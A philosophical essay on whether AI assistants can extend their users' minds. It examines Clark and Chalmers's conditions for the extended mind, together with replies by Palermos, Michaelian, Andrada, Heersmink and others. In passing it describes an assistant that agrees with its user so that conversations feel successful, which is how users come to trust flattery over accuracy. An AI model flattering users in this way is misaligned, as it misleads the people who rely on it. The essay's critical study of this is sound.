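In *Knowledge and Cognitive Integration*, Palermos builds a general account on this readiness to respond. Nobody can give reasons for each of the millions of beliefs they hold. He argues that people instead need a reliable process that works together with their other abilities, and a desire to believe what is true. They may then trust the process as long as they have no doubts about it, because they would notice if something went wrong.

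Two examples that Palermos takes from the philosopher John Greco show what this excludes. In one, a brain lesion reliably makes a man believe he has one. The belief is true, but it has no apparent source and fits with nothing else he thinks, so he would have reason to reject it. In the other, a student in a maths test picks the right method on a whim. She could as easily have picked a wrong one and, unlike Otto, who uses his notebook all the time, she hasn't used the method often enough to find out when it fails.

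Palermos thinks the extended mind thesis already contains this requirement. If Otto's notebook had often misled him, he would have noticed and begun to scrutinise it, so a resource that escapes scrutiny must have a good record. But this inference works only for people who find out when they have been wrong, and a user may never discover a resource's mistakes. Some of Claude's users, for instance, apparently adopted false beliefs in conversations that they later rated highly.

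Clark objects instead that Palermos still asks for too much. Palermos writes that the person "must be able to become aware" that a process is unreliable in some circumstances. Clark takes this to mean conscious awareness, which would require Otto to at least be able to step back and inspect his notebook.

Clark offers this reading cautiously, and the footnotes in Palermos suggest that their positions are closer than it implies. One note describes a person who sees a cat asleep on the couch and believes it is there, but who suspends judgment when something like a mouse darts across the floor. She distinguishes good views from poor ones without having any beliefs about how reliable her eyes are. Another note cites research suggesting that people start to reason carefully when something feels difficult to process. On this account, much of the monitoring is already unconscious, and people become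 aware only when there is a problem. A feeling of difficulty would be little help against an assistant whose false answers read as smoothly as its true ones. Clark wants to show that a person can do without awareness even when there is a problem.

### How a brain could weigh its sources

To show this, Clark draws on predictive theories of the brain, which hold that the brain constantly uses what it has learned to predict sensory signals. When a prediction is wrong, the mismatch produces an error signal, and the brain revises its guess. The hollow-face illusion shows that predictions can override visual evidence. From a modest distance, the back of a mask looks like an ordinary face with the nose sticking out, because a lifetime of seeing faces leads the brain to expect that shape.

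Always seeing what one expects would be dangerous, so the brain also needs to weight each source of information by its estimated reliability. This unconscious adjustment is called precision weighting, and Clark compares it to a volume control. The brain turns vision up in good light and down in fog, and it learns when to do so the same way it learns to predict, by making predictions and correcting them.

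In statistics, the precision of a source is 1 divided by the variance of its errors. If two unbiased sources with independent errors give the values *x*₁ and *x*₂, and their precisions are *p*₁ and *p*₂, the standard way to combine them is a weighted average:

(*p*₁*x*₁ + *p*₂*x*₂) / (*p*₁ + *p*₂)

Say a room feels like 18°C to someone whose impressions are typically off by 2 degrees, while a thermometer that is typically off by 1 degree reads 22°C. The precisions are ¼ and 1, and the combined estimate is 21.2°C. If the thermometer were typically off by 10 degrees, its precision would be 1/100, and the estimate would drop to about 18.2°C. A brain that did something like this would give the thermometer a lot of weight or almost none, depending on its precision, and the person could be unaware of the change.

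### Temp2 ignores the thermometer

Clark now replaces Temp with Temp2, whose helper also takes Wednesdays off. Each morning before work, Temp2 sees the day of the week on her computer screen. Over time her brain comes to associate the word "Wednesday" with bad information from the thermometer, and it gives the thermometer less weight on that day. She may still look at the thermometer on Wednesdays, but she doesn't take in the reading. She never notices that she distrusts it, and need never have thought about its reliability. If the helper started taking Tuesdays off instead, her brain would slowly adjust.

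Clark considers this a genuine form of epistemic hygiene, and thinks Otto could have it too. The mechanism is in Otto's brain, but it can assess information from the notebook just as it does information from memory. When it rates the notebook highly and uses an entry to guide action, it has in effect endorsed the entry. Otto never has to scrutinise the notebook, so neither half of the dilemma applies to him. Clark says the result could be called a very weak version of Pritchard's view or a sophisticated reliabilism, in which the brain estimates the reliability of its own sources.

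If endorsement works this way, it can be automatic and still be regulated. Otto accepts the entry without a conscious check, but the process that led him to accept it could have led him not to. Temp2's case also suggests that Otto could lose some of the beliefs in his notebook without ever becoming suspicious of it. For example, if his brain learned to ignore the entries he had scribbled in a hurry, he would no longer endorse them.

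In *Extending the predictive mind* (2024), Clark argues that predictive processing explains how the brain comes to use the right outside resources at the right time. An experiment by Sparrow and colleagues, which Wheeler describes, fits this picture. Participants typed forty trivia statements into a computer. Half believed that the computer would save the statements and half that it would delete them, and the experimenters asked half of each group to try to remember them. Those who expected the computer to delete the statements later recalled more of them, but being asked to remember made no significant difference. People's memories seem to have adjusted to what they thought would be available, whether or not they were trying to remember. But the experimenters had told them what to expect, and only about whether the statements would be available, not whether they were true, so the experiment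 doesn't show that brains learn unaided which sources are accurate.

The Temp2 case also leaves much of Pritchard's original problem unsolved. From Thursday to Tuesday the thermometer is still broken, and the helper still makes the room's temperature match its reading. Temp2's brain has learned when the thermometer is wrong, but not why it is right the rest of the time, so she is no better prepared than Temp if the helper falls ill. If Temp lacks knowledge because the facts follow his beliefs, then Temp2 lacks it too on those six days. Clark could answer that she does as well as a Temp who consciously noticed the trouble with Wednesdays. That seems right, but it mainly shows that the weak condition is easy to meet.

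### What the learning needs

Clark's example makes it easy for Temp2's brain to learn when to distrust the thermometer, because all the errors fall on the same day of the week and her screen shows the day. If the helper took a random day off each week, the thermometer would be wrong just as often, but her brain could learn only that it is right about 86% of the time. Her brain could then trust all the readings a little less, but not pick out the bad ones.

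In the earlier calculation of missed errors, *d* was the share of wrong answers that a person rejects and *r* the share of right answers that she rejects. For Temp2, *d* is 1 and *r* is 0. Without a cue to distinguish good readings from bad, *d* and *r* are equal. In that case, if every right answer the person rejects becomes an error, rejecting answers helps only when the source is wrong more than half the time, even if she corrects every mistake she catches.

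Twin Otto has no such cue. His notebook has served him well, and the entry for 51st Street looks like all the others. He would go to the wrong street even if his brain estimated the notebook's overall reliability perfectly. Experiments are needed to find out whether AI assistants' errors come with cues that people can use.

Temp2 also gets feedback from acting on the thermometer's readings. On Wednesdays, things go wrong soon enough for her brain to connect the failure with the thermometer. Similarly, if Otto has the wrong museum address, he finds out when he arrives. Bad pension advice, however, may do no visible harm for decades, and by then the person may blame the stock market instead. Clark suggests that people can trust replacement lenses from the start perhaps because they can so easily check that the lenses work.

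Payment and immediate feedback together made Shaw and Nave's participants reject more wrong answers. But the experiment had only seven puzzles, which left little time for slow, unconscious learning. The participants probably became more careful on purpose, so the result is little evidence for Clark's mechanism.

The brain can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Clark describes it as learning which sources track the truth, "or at any rate" help behaviour succeed, but a source can do one without the other. An assistant that agrees with its user may make a conversation feel like a success, and a brain that learned from that feeling would come to trust the assistant more when it was flattering than when it was right. Clark's evidence for the power of unconscious learning includes research on implicit bias, the associations that affect people's judgments of others without their awareness.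 That research shows equally well that unconscious learning can go badly wrong.

The source must also stay the same long enough for its user to learn when to trust it. If the helper switched to Tuesdays, Temp2 would for a while trust the thermometer on the day it was unreliable and ignore it on a day it was reliable. With only one Tuesday a week, ten lessons would take her ten weeks. An AI company might change its assistant's model again before users had learned how the last version behaved.

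A change of subject can cause the same trouble as a change of model. Palermos discusses Barney, who drives through countryside full of convincing fake barns and happens to look at the only real one. His eyesight is still good and his belief is true, but he would have believed the same about any of the fakes, so many philosophers deny that he knows it is a barn. His experience of barns elsewhere gives him no warning. Someone who has learned to trust an assistant on familiar subjects may be in much the same position when they ask about an unfamiliar one on which it is often wrong.

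Finally, lowering the weight of one source changes the answer only if there is another source. When there is only one, its precision cancels out of the formula for combining sources, since *p*₁*x*₁ / *p*₁ = *x*₁. Someone who distrusts a thermometer can fall back on how warm the room feels, but Otto has no other information about where the museum is. A low rating for the notebook could make him less sure of 53rd Street, but it wouldn't give him a different address. His uncertainty is useful only if it makes him wait or ask somebody, and by then he has probably started checking consciously. People who consult an assistant about something they know nothing about are in the same position, so unconscious regulation can at best prompt them to check consciously.

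### Caution and fluid use

Clark accepts that conscious care is useful. If a calculator gives a number far from a person's rough estimate, she can ask whether the calculator is faulty or she pressed the wrong key. She can do this only because she can think about her own methods. The same capacity lets people teach one another to test their beliefs and sources, which, as Pritchard argues, prepares students to cope when conditions change. Slow unconscious learning is weakest when that happens. But Clark maintains that conscious scrutiny is not part of what makes a resource belong to a mind, and that it temporarily works against this. He calls it "simply icing on the cake" as far as having a mind goes.

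Tools can also help the brain to set its weights. Clark borrows an example from the philosopher Krist Vaesen about Sissi, who operates an airport security scanner. The work is boring, and she can miss suspicious objects when her attention lapses. Newer scanners therefore occasionally project a false image of a suspicious object. These images keep her alert, give her more practice than the rare real threats do, and let her supervisors check whether she is paying attention.

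Clark ends the paper with a question for future research, asking how the designers and users of new tools can be properly cautious while still aiming to make the tools a fluid part of their thinking. He calls this a "delicate balancing act" and doesn't say how to manage it. His own example suggests that part of the answer is to make a tool's unreliable outputs look different from its reliable ones, so that users have a cue to learn from, like Wednesday in the example.

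But reliability can't be the only consideration. In a chapter that NDPR also summarises, Isaac Record and Boaz Miller examine drivers who navigate with their phones, and argue that people have a responsibility to check their technology in many situations, especially when the stakes are high. Precision in Clark's sense is an estimate of reliability and doesn't take into account how much harm a mistake would do.

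In *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025), Clark argues that it is basic human nature to build hybrid thinking systems that fluidly incorporate non-biological resources. He thinks recognising this should change how people see AI's threats and promises. If people are going to think with AI systems, an obvious recommendation is that they become better judges of what to trust. This would be consistent with the 2015 paper, which treats active scrutiny as very important for knowledge, but it would shift some of that judgement from the brain's unconscious estimates to skills people deliberately learn.

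An assistant could still be part of such a person's mind if the skill, once learned, no longer required conscious thought. Experienced readers often disregard a dubious website at a glance, without considering why. If users came to treat an assistant's doubtful answers the same way, their judgment would be part of the unreflective regulation that Clark describes. But if they still had to weigh each answer consciously, the assistant would remain a piece of equipment by the 2015 standard, however much they learned from it.

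## The case that minds do not endorse automatically

Under Clark's defence, users of an assistant can either judge its answers without conscious thought or treat it as equipment rather than part of their minds. This choice assumes that people mostly accept what they retrieve from memory. Michaelian (2012), in *Is external memory memory?*, uses psychological research to argue that they don't. If brains routinely reject what they retrieve, then Clark and Chalmers held Otto's notebook to a standard that Inga's memory doesn't meet, and a resource might be part of someone's mind even if she vets the information she gets from it.

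### How memory fails three of the four conditions

Michaelian holds that human memory must meet any correct set of conditions for memory. He thinks the four conditions fit a picture of memory as a container for beliefs. A person stores something she believes, it stays unchanged, and she later retrieves it and believes it again. This describes a notebook well, but he argues that it is wrong about the brain at every stage.

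The brain stores what is relevant, whether or not the person believes it. Someone can remember a rumour for years without ever having thought it true. People are better at recognising words later if they thought about what the words meant rather than how they sounded, and they retain information better if they considered its relevance to survival. Neither effect depends on belief, so memory does not meet the past-endorsement condition.

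Memories also change as the brain stores and retrieves them. Unlike Otto's notebook, memory can gain an entry just because it fits with the others. In a standard experiment, people study a list of related words such as "bed", "dream" and "pyjamas", and later falsely remember that "sleep" was on it.

What a person retrieves from memory may be inaccurate, or something they never believed, so it needs vetting. Michaelian describes two ways the brain vets it. In source monitoring, the brain judges where a memory probably came from, using clues such as how detailed it is and how it relates to other information. For instance, a vague memory of locking the door may come from having meant to lock it. The brain can also treat fluency, how easily something comes to mind, as a sign of accuracy. The person then accepts or rejects what they retrieved, and Michaelian says that rejection is common.

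Michaelian thinks the easy access condition fails too, because forgetting makes much of what people have stored inaccessible at any given time. Without forgetting, every cue would bring back an overwhelming number of memories. That leaves only the first condition, which he reads as constant access to the resource.

Some psychologists might dispute the point about vetting. A commenter on *The Inga-Otto Thought Experiment* cites work by Daniel Gilbert suggesting that people endorse their thoughts by default and need effort to reject them. If so, someone who is tired or rushed may keep a belief they would otherwise have rejected. Inga would then be more like Otto than Michaelian allows.

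### Otto under the revised conditions

Michaelian changes the conditions to fit this picture of memory:

1. The person has constant access to the resource.
2. At least some of the information in it is available to her, in the right circumstances.
3. She determines whether to endorse or reject what she retrieves, but trusts at least some of it.
4. The resource stores information according to its relevance to her.

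Otto still meets the conditions, since he always has the notebook with him, can find things in it, and presumably writes down only what matters to him. On the third condition, Michaelian says that Otto does decide whether to endorse each entry and simply chooses to endorse them all. An Otto who rejected half his entries would also pass, so the revised condition allows checking without requiring it. Automatic acceptance, which oversight researchers warn against, is no longer required. But Twin Otto also meets the revised condition, and he still walks to 51st Street because his notebook has the wrong address.

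Michaelian bases his case on memory's function rather than on the revised conditions, because those conditions ignore how memory rebuilds what it retrieves. There is growing evidence that the same brain network is involved in remembering the past and imagining the future. He concludes that memory's function is to construct useful representations, including of things that have not happened, and that it preserves information only as a means to this. People make notebooks to preserve information unchanged, so on this view external memory is not a kind of memory.

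This does not refute the extended mind thesis, as Michaelian himself stresses. Under the parity principle, a process counts as thinking if people would call it thinking had it happened in the head, whether or not the brain already does anything similar. If someone were born with a patch of brain that stored text exactly and returned it on demand, people would still count it as part of her mind, even though it would be unlike ordinary memory. Popple (2026), in *The Write Kind of Memory*, starts from a similar view of memory and concludes that the thesis fails because Otto's notebook lacks important features of Inga's memory. That is a fair objection to comparing Otto with Inga, but the thesis could be true even if the comparison is poor.

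A bigger difficulty for Michaelian is that Clark and Chalmers were writing about belief. He considers this defence and replies that he cannot see what the conditions could be for, if not memory. Yet on his own account, something in memory counts as a standing belief if the person tends to endorse it when she retrieves it. The rumour is not one of her beliefs, because she would reject it. Endorsement on retrieval therefore still separates beliefs from everything else in memory, and Michaelian has dropped only the requirement that it be automatic. If a user often rejects what she retrieves from a resource, the contents she would reject are not her beliefs, though the others might be.

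### Careful Otto and careful Inga

Michaelian does not say whether a resource can remain part of a person's mind if she checks it consciously. Andrada argues in *Mind the notebook* (2019) that it can. Clark avoids the extended knowledge dilemma by making the vetting unconscious. Andrada instead rejects the dilemma's assumption that a resource can be part of someone's thinking only if that person is mostly unaware of it. She argues that extended thinking is compatible with active epistemic hygiene, in which the person herself takes care over the source.

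Andrada compares a careful Otto with a careful Inga. On the view of the mind that Clark uses, something works as memory if it stores and retrieves information that guides what a person does, however much attention this takes. Heersmink and Carter (2017), in *The philosophy of memory technologies*, point out that a person who hears a deadline may have to repeat it and connect it with things she already knows before it enters her long-term memory. They also describe people who memorise a shopping list by imagining a walk through their house, with the wine on the kitchen table and a baguette by the front door, and then imagine the walk again in the shop. This is deliberate work, and it happens in the head. If conscious effort does not put these memories outside the mind, it is hard to see why it should put Otto's notebook outside his. Andrada accepts that careful people may differ from careless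 ones in what they know and how they know it.

*Transparency and the Phenomenology of Extended Cognition*, a later paper by Andrada, questions the idea that a tool must go unnoticed to be part of someone's thinking. She traces the idea partly to Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus's influential theory of skill, in which experts act automatically and pay attention to what they are doing only in unusual circumstances. Against this, she cites the philosopher Barbara Montero's account of a classical guitarist who thinks about his movements throughout a performance. Paying attention also need not feel like hard work, as video game players know. People do not always find even their own bodies easy to ignore. The philosopher Iris Young wrote that some women experience their bodies as a burden, but those bodies are still theirs.

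The guitarist is weaker evidence than he seems, because he attends to his fingers without wondering whether to believe them. Otto could read his notebook just as attentively and still accept every entry, whereas Clark's dilemma is about an Otto who takes responsibility for the notebook's reliability. The comparison with Inga works better because people sometimes doubt their memories, and their memory is still part of their mind when they do. For example, a woman on her way to work may wonder whether she locked the door, try to recall turning the key, and decide that she only meant to.

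Another paper, Andrada's *Epistemic complementarity*, gives a reason for conscious checks. Clark's position implies that people should not have to inspect an external resource if they do not inspect their memories. Andrada replies that the two differ, so keeping them reliable may take different practices. She compares these practices to ordinary hygiene, which can also be overdone. A television advertisement described in Heersmink (2014), *Dimensions of integration in embedded and extended cognitive systems*, illustrates the difference. A parent shops from a list on a phone while a child at home adds things he wants. The child could not edit a list in the parent's head, so the list on the phone needs a kind of care that memory does not.

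*Mind the notebook* deals with processes of thinking and takes no position on whether beliefs can extend beyond the body. The cautious Otto who rings the museum may well be thinking with his notebook, but he still had no earlier belief about the street. Andrada's argument therefore supports the claim that people can think with a resource while checking it, but it does not show that someone who checks each entry already believed it.

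### Integration by degrees

Clark and Andrada disagree about where to draw a line, whereas Heersmink treats the connection between a person and a tool as a matter of degree. He describes it along eight dimensions (see the table in the next part). At one extreme is a tool that its user carries everywhere, has adapted to her needs and exchanges information with continuously. At the other is something like a road sign she passes once. In between, there may be no clear answer as to whether the tool is part of her thinking or just an aid to it. Heersmink and Sutton have since applied the approach to people's use of online information.

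Trust, one of the dimensions, is implicit when people assume that information is true without evaluating it, and explicit when they evaluate it first and then decide that it is true. Otto trusts his notebook implicitly because he wrote it. People also implicitly trust maps, dictionaries and railway timetables, because many others rely on them and the publishers have good reputations. The philosopher Robert Clowes suggested that trust and transparency matter most, at least for external memory. Heersmink declines to rank the dimensions, because ranking them would encourage people to overlook the lower-ranked ones. So a tool can be closely integrated with its user's thinking in other ways even if she always checks its outputs.

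José Hernández-Orallo and Karina Vold apply a graded view to AI in *AI Extenders* (2019). They place AI extenders on a continuum between systems only loosely connected to their users and abilities that users have fully internalised. They count a tool as an extender if it helps a person think and she loses at least that benefit when she loses the tool. She does not have to endorse its outputs automatically. A machine translation tool could easily qualify even if a translator corrects every sentence of its drafts, provided she now works much more slowly without it.

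### Converting weights and checking doses

Suppose a nurse uses an assistant for two jobs. She asks it to convert a child's weight, and it answers that 44 pounds is about 20 kilograms. She accepts this and moves on. Then she asks about a drug, and it answers that the dose is 15 milligrams per kilogram. She looks this up in the hospital's drug guide before giving the child 300 milligrams. Here is how her two uses of the assistant might compare on Heersmink's dimensions:

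| Dimension | What it describes | Converting weights | Looking up doses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Information flow | How information passes between person and tool | Question and answer | Question and answer |
| Reliability | How dependably she can get at the information | High | High |
| Durability | How lasting or often repeated the use is | Many times a day | Several times a day |
| Trust | Whether she takes the information to be true | Implicit | Explicit, after checking |
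| Procedural transparency | How easily she operates the tool | High | High |
| Informational transparency | How easily she understands the output | High | High |
| Individualisation | How far she has adapted the tool to herself | Low | Low |
| Transformation | How far using it has changed her or the tool | She no longer converts in her head | Little |

On this view, the assistant is somewhat less integrated with her thinking about doses than with her thinking about weights. Clark would say that it can work as part of her mind when she converts weights but is equipment when she looks up doses. By Andrada's argument, it could be part of her thinking in both cases. Both uses also meet Michaelian's third condition, since in each she can reject answers and trusts some of them. None of these views implies that she should stop checking doses.

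But her two uses of the assistant are not independent. If it mistakenly gives the weight as 44 kilograms, she will calculate a dose of 660 milligrams, more than double the right one. Checking the drug guide will not reveal the error, because 15 milligrams per kilogram is correct. To be safe, she has to check the final dose, including the conversion she would normally accept without thought. She would probably notice, though, that the child in front of her does not weigh 44 kilograms. This resembles the monitoring that Michaelian describes, because she notices that the answer does not fit with other information she has.

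### Whether every reference book would count

The main objection to dropping the automatic endorsement condition is that far too much would then count as part of the mind. Philosophers call this problem cognitive bloat, and the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Extended cognition* lists it among the main objections to the whole approach. For example, someone with an encyclopaedia on her phone always has it with her. When she consults it, considers what it says and accepts what seems right, she is doing roughly what Michaelian says people do with their memories.

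The requirement of automatic endorsement never excluded much, though, since a tourist may believe a guidebook at once without having believed its contents beforehand. Other conditions have to exclude the guidebook, and they may also exclude the encyclopaedia.

According to Michaelian, the fourth revised condition could exclude the encyclopaedia, since its editors did not choose the articles for their relevance to her. But suppose she has saved hundreds of newspaper articles on her phone to read later. She chose each one for its relevance to her, and she would believe most of them if she read them. The articles meet all four revised conditions, although she does not yet know what they say.

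Requiring past endorsement would exclude the unread articles, but Michaelian rejected this condition for good reason, since people remember things they never believed. The philosopher Robert Rupert objected in 2004 that the condition privileges the process of endorsing, which is internal. The more the notebook's status depends on what once happened in Otto's head, the weaker the case that his mind extends beyond it. The condition would also rule out most of what people learn from an assistant, since they usually ask it about things they do not already know.

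Heersmink answers that a reference book is integrated with its reader's thinking only to a small degree. Information flows one way, from the book to the reader, and she has usually not adapted the book to herself. He also avoids any rule that a tool is part of the mind if it does a certain thing, because such a rule would invite bloat. But his dimensions often cannot settle a comparison. Because they have no weights, one tool ranks above another only if it scores at least as high on every dimension. Otto's notebook probably outranks a newspaper in this way. But an assistant may exchange information with its user more continuously than a notebook does, while the notebook is more personal and its owner trusts it more, so neither outranks the other. The dimensions also don't determine whether someone believed a fact before looking it up.

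One could also accept more extended thinking without accepting many more extended beliefs. The nurse might be thinking with the drug guide while she uses it, much as the Tetris player thinks with the button, without already believing all the doses in it. This seems to me the best of the replies, and it suits Andrada's argument, which is about thinking rather than belief. But it makes the extended mind thesis less surprising. The claim that people think with books while reading them is close to the more conservative view that thinking happens in the head and relies heavily on tools. The bolder claim, that Otto believed the address before he opened his notebook, still requires him to be ready to accept the entry unchecked.

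### Two meanings of "automatic"

Part of the disagreement between Michaelian and Clark is over what "automatically" means. When Clark says that Otto endorses an entry automatically, he means that Otto does not usually scrutinise it. Michaelian takes automatic endorsement to mean that nothing vets a memory between its retrieval and its acceptance. Suppose Inga recalls the museum's address immediately and without doubt, but only because her brain has registered how easily the memory came. She endorses the address automatically in Clark's sense but not in Michaelian's. Clark's own mechanism, precision weighting, would not be automatic in Michaelian's sense either, because it can lead the brain to ignore a source.

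Clark and Michaelian disagree in substance about what happens when vetting becomes conscious. Michaelian does not say whether the monitoring he describes is conscious, but his revised conditions allow for both conscious and unconscious monitoring. On Clark's account, Otto's notebook stops being part of his mind for as long as he scrutinises it. The woman who wonders whether she locked her door is a problem for this account, since her memory remains part of her mind while she questions it. Clark could reasonably answer that a brief doubt is compatible with trust that is only "more or less" automatic, but that answer would also allow people to check an AI assistant occasionally.

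Unlike precision weighting, Michaelian's monitoring also responds to how much it currently matters to get something right. Even if her assistant is equally reliable about weights and doses, the nurse may hesitate over the dose because a mistake could harm the child. This sensitivity to stakes is closer to what oversight researchers want from people.

It is less clear that such monitoring would work on an external resource. Memories differ in how detailed they are and how easily they come to mind, which gives some indication of their accuracy. Twin Otto's wrong entry and an assistant's false answers may offer no such clues. Michaelian recommends studying realistic uses of external memory, such as tasks "where source monitoring is not an issue". But source monitoring often is an issue when people rely on an assistant for facts they cannot judge.

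## Whether an AI assistant meets the four conditions

Otto's notebook only gives him back what he wrote in it. The assistants on sale in late 2026 can do something similar, because they save details from earlier conversations and search their users' files. But they also produce claims their users have never seen before. An assistant may meet Clark and Chalmers's four conditions in the first role and fail them in the second, so the two roles need separate treatment.

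Osler (2025), in *Hallucinating with AI*, replaces Otto's notebook with a chatbot. Her character LLM-Otto relies on its record of their past conversations to remind him of his favourite places in New York. Such features already exist, and Osler quotes OpenAI's description of one: "The more you use ChatGPT, the more useful it becomes". Suppose LLM-Otto also asks which museum in the city has the best photographs. The answer about his favourites draws on things he once said. The answer about photographs comes from the model, perhaps with help from a web search, and he may never have considered the question before. Here is how the conditions apply to each:

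| Condition | Returning what the user stored | Producing new claims |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Constant use | Met on subjects where the user nearly always asks | Met on subjects where the user nearly always asks |
| Easy access | Mostly met, though a search can miss an entry | Met for getting an answer, but the answer may change |
| Automatic endorsement | Depends on the user | Depends on the user |
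| Past endorsement | Met if the user endorsed the entry and it is there for that reason | Not met |

### Constant use and easy access

The first condition is that a person rarely acts without consulting the resource when it would be relevant. An AI assistant has something to offer on almost any decision, so hardly anyone could meet this condition in every area of life. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites a Pew Research Center survey in which 31% of American adults reported interacting with AI several times a day, but this doesn't show how often they act without consulting it. For assistants, the condition makes sense only when applied to one subject at a time. A programmer, for example, might never write a database query without asking her assistant but make decisions outside work without it.

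The access condition looks easier to meet. Record and Miller write in *Taking iPhone Seriously* that Chalmers thinks his iPhone meets the criteria for extending his mind, and that Clark agrees. An assistant on the same phone is just as accessible. It stops working when the signal drops or the service goes down, but Clark and Chalmers allowed for temporary lapses because brains have them too, as during sleep.

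A user who can reach the assistant may still be unable to reach a particular piece of information. *ChatGPT, extended* (Smart, Clowes and Clark 2025) describes a chatbot called Digital Andy that answers questions about Clark's philosophy by searching his publications. When it searched them in long sections, it could not tell that Clark had a cat called Lolo, which one of his books mentions. When it searched paragraph by paragraph, it found the passage. Someone whose assistant searches her notes may likewise be told that she has no note on a subject when she wrote one last year. Otto could at least leaf through his notebook. Michaelian would point out that people also can't recall much of what is stored in their memory, so this counts only mildly against the assistant.

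A provider can also change what the user gets. Osler borrows an example from the philosopher Robert Clowes, in which Cloud-Otto keeps his favourite places in an app. After an upgrade, the free version lists the ten most popular places instead of his own, and he visits those without realising that anything has changed. The same could happen to LLM-Otto if his provider started charging for the record of past conversations and the free chatbot gave generic suggestions instead. He would still have easy access to an answer, but not to his own information, and unlike in an outage, he would have no sign that anything was missing.

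An assistant's new claims also change. Heersmink, de Rooij and colleagues report in *A phenomenology and epistemology of large language models* that when they asked ChatGPT when Leonardo painted the Mona Lisa, it answered 1815 in March 2023, almost three centuries after his death, and 1502 in July. If someone relied on ChatGPT for all her art history, and whatever it would have told her counted as her standing belief, then she would have changed her mind about the painting between March and July without once thinking about it, which is hard to accept. Today's models would not make this mistake, but any update that alters an answer raises the same problem.

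### Endorsement now and in the past

Whether someone endorses an AI assistant's answers automatically depends on the person. Some of Shaw and Nave's participants, for example, rejected wrong answers that others accepted.

Heersmink and colleagues help to explain why a chatbot's answers are easy to accept. Its inner workings are opaque, since users don't know exactly what data went into the model or why a question led to a particular answer. But it is transparent in use in two ways. A practised user stops noticing the interface and thinks about her task, as a carpenter does when using a hammer, and the answers are in plain language that takes no effort to understand. Users also find it hard not to treat something that writes "I" as a person. These features encourage trust, and they are the best evidence that an assistant can feel as much a part of someone's thinking as Otto's notebook does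 to him.

Heersmink and colleagues consider this trust a danger. People usually accept what others tell them, and some philosophers think they are entitled to, because an intelligible statement normally comes from a rational source. A chatbot's false answers are as intelligible and sound as confident as its true ones, so a habit that works well with people can lead users to believe false answers. Heersmink and colleagues want chatbots to point to sources and indicate how confident they are, even if conversation flows less easily. By Clark's standard, an assistant that kept prompting its user to scrutinise it would become more like equipment and less like part of the user's mind.

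They also describe how spotting an obviously false answer breaks a user's flow. She stops to think about the answer and may start to doubt the earlier ones. Clark said that this kind of suspicion would mean the notebook was no longer part of Otto's mind. With an assistant, the third condition could hold, fail and hold again within a day.

The two functions differ more clearly on past endorsement. LLM-Otto's favourite places meet this condition if they are in the record because he told the chatbot he liked them. The claim about photographs does not meet it, because he had no opinion on the claim until he read the answer.

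But he may accept that answer at once, without questioning it, and the assistant may save the conversation. If he asks again next month, the assistant may return a claim he has already endorsed, which can make it equivalent to a notebook entry.

Not everything in storage qualifies, either. An assistant may save a remark that its user meant as a joke or a summary she never read, and her files may include reports she has never opened. Assistants also often rewrite what they retrieve. Osler imagines that LLM-Otto asks for his favourite places, and the chatbot adds an invented "Yankee Museum for Contemporary Art" to the real ones, so he wanders around Manhattan looking for it. Osler suggests that if the chatbot also generated a picture of him there, he might even seem to remember the visit. The fourth condition correctly excludes the invented museum from his earlier beliefs, but LLM-Otto cannot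 apply it because the real and invented places look alike to him. An assistant that showed him his own words, with the date, would be much closer to a notebook.

How much the failure matters depends on whether the fourth condition is required. Clark and Chalmers called it arguable, and Michaelian rejects it. Without it, a trusting user would count as already believing almost everything her assistant could tell her. Critics made a similar point about people with search engines. It seems better to say that she learns these things when she reads them.

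### A language model with its own notebook

In a paper on language models and the extended mind, Clark, Smart and Clowes consider whether the model's mind, so to speak, could extend into an external store, rather than whether the model extends its user's mind. Some of their arguments apply to both questions.

Digital Andy draws on 58 of Clark's publications, nearly a million words, divided into 7,931 paragraphs. A program turned each paragraph into a list of 1,536 numbers, so that passages with similar meanings got similar numbers. When somebody asks a question, an app converts it in the same way, finds the 20 closest paragraphs and puts them into the prompt for a language model, GPT-3.5. With its default instructions and no retrieved text, the model answered "Who is Otto?" with a remark about the name's Germanic origins, but it identified him correctly when given the retrieved text.

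Smart and colleagues raise two doubts about whether the database is part of an extended system. One is that the model already knew much of Clark's work. When they told it to impersonate Clark, it answered some questions well without retrieving anything. In reply, they imagine that Inga uses a notebook even though she could have remembered the address. If the entry guides what she does, it shouldn't matter that she could have got the address another way. The same goes for someone who asks an assistant about something she could have recalled, so a good memory doesn't automatically make someone a worse candidate for an extended mind than Otto.

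The other doubt is that the model never decides to look anything up. Otto opens his own notebook, whereas the app does the searching for Digital Andy. The paper therefore concludes that Digital Andy is not an extended system, though the authors note in a footnote that they disagree about how much this matters. Models that decide when to search avoid the problem.

A person who asks her assistant a question has started the search herself, even if the assistant carries it out. Smart and colleagues allow that George, who looks things up for Otto, might be part of the network behind Otto's beliefs if he responds to Otto's requests or anticipates what Otto needs. An assistant that finds a saved address on request could play the same part. But Smart and colleagues also ask why the app should belong to Digital Andy's thinking rather than the reverse, given that every process begins and ends with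 the app. In an ordinary chat, the process begins and ends with the user. That is less clear when an assistant starts a task unprompted and asks her only to approve the result.

### Keeping the assistant under review

A notebook that was reliable last year is probably reliable now, but an AI assistant's underlying model may have been replaced. Oliveira (2025), in *Rethinking human-AI interactions through the maintainability*, therefore adds a fourth condition, maintainability, to the three that Clark listed in *Memento's Revenge*. A person must keep evaluating whether the resource is available, trustworthy and accessible, and must stop using it as part of her thinking if it isn't. Otherwise, Oliveira argues, a resource judged to meet the conditions at the start would continue to count as part of her thinking however much it changed.

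Oliveira also worries that an AI system can change its user. He cites research suggesting that automated recommendations shift people's taste in music, although nobody designed them to. Such changes make his condition harder to meet, because a user whose standards had shifted might keep approving of the assistant that shifted them. He wants AI systems to have an off switch and advises people to delay integrating AI into their thinking until they understand it better.

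Constant evaluation conflicts with automatic endorsement if the user has to evaluate every answer. But she could accept answers as they come and review the assistant's record once a month, or whenever the provider changes the model. On Clark's view, the assistant might stop being part of her mind during the review and become part of it again afterwards.

Oliveira's maintainability condition works better as advice about what to rely on than as a test of what belongs to a mind. Inga cannot discard her memory if it starts to fail, and Otto's failing memory is still his. A rule that excluded everything a person cannot evaluate and discard would exclude much of the brain, and the parity principle gives no reason to be stricter with things outside the head.

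### Consulted or part of the mind

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* argues that a well-used language model is not part of its user's mind because it fails the third condition, automatic endorsement. Language models estimate their own accuracy poorly, so nobody should endorse their outputs automatically. A person who uses one well therefore checks its outputs, so the model is "consulted, not extended". The paper's preferred term for such systems is "AI extenders".

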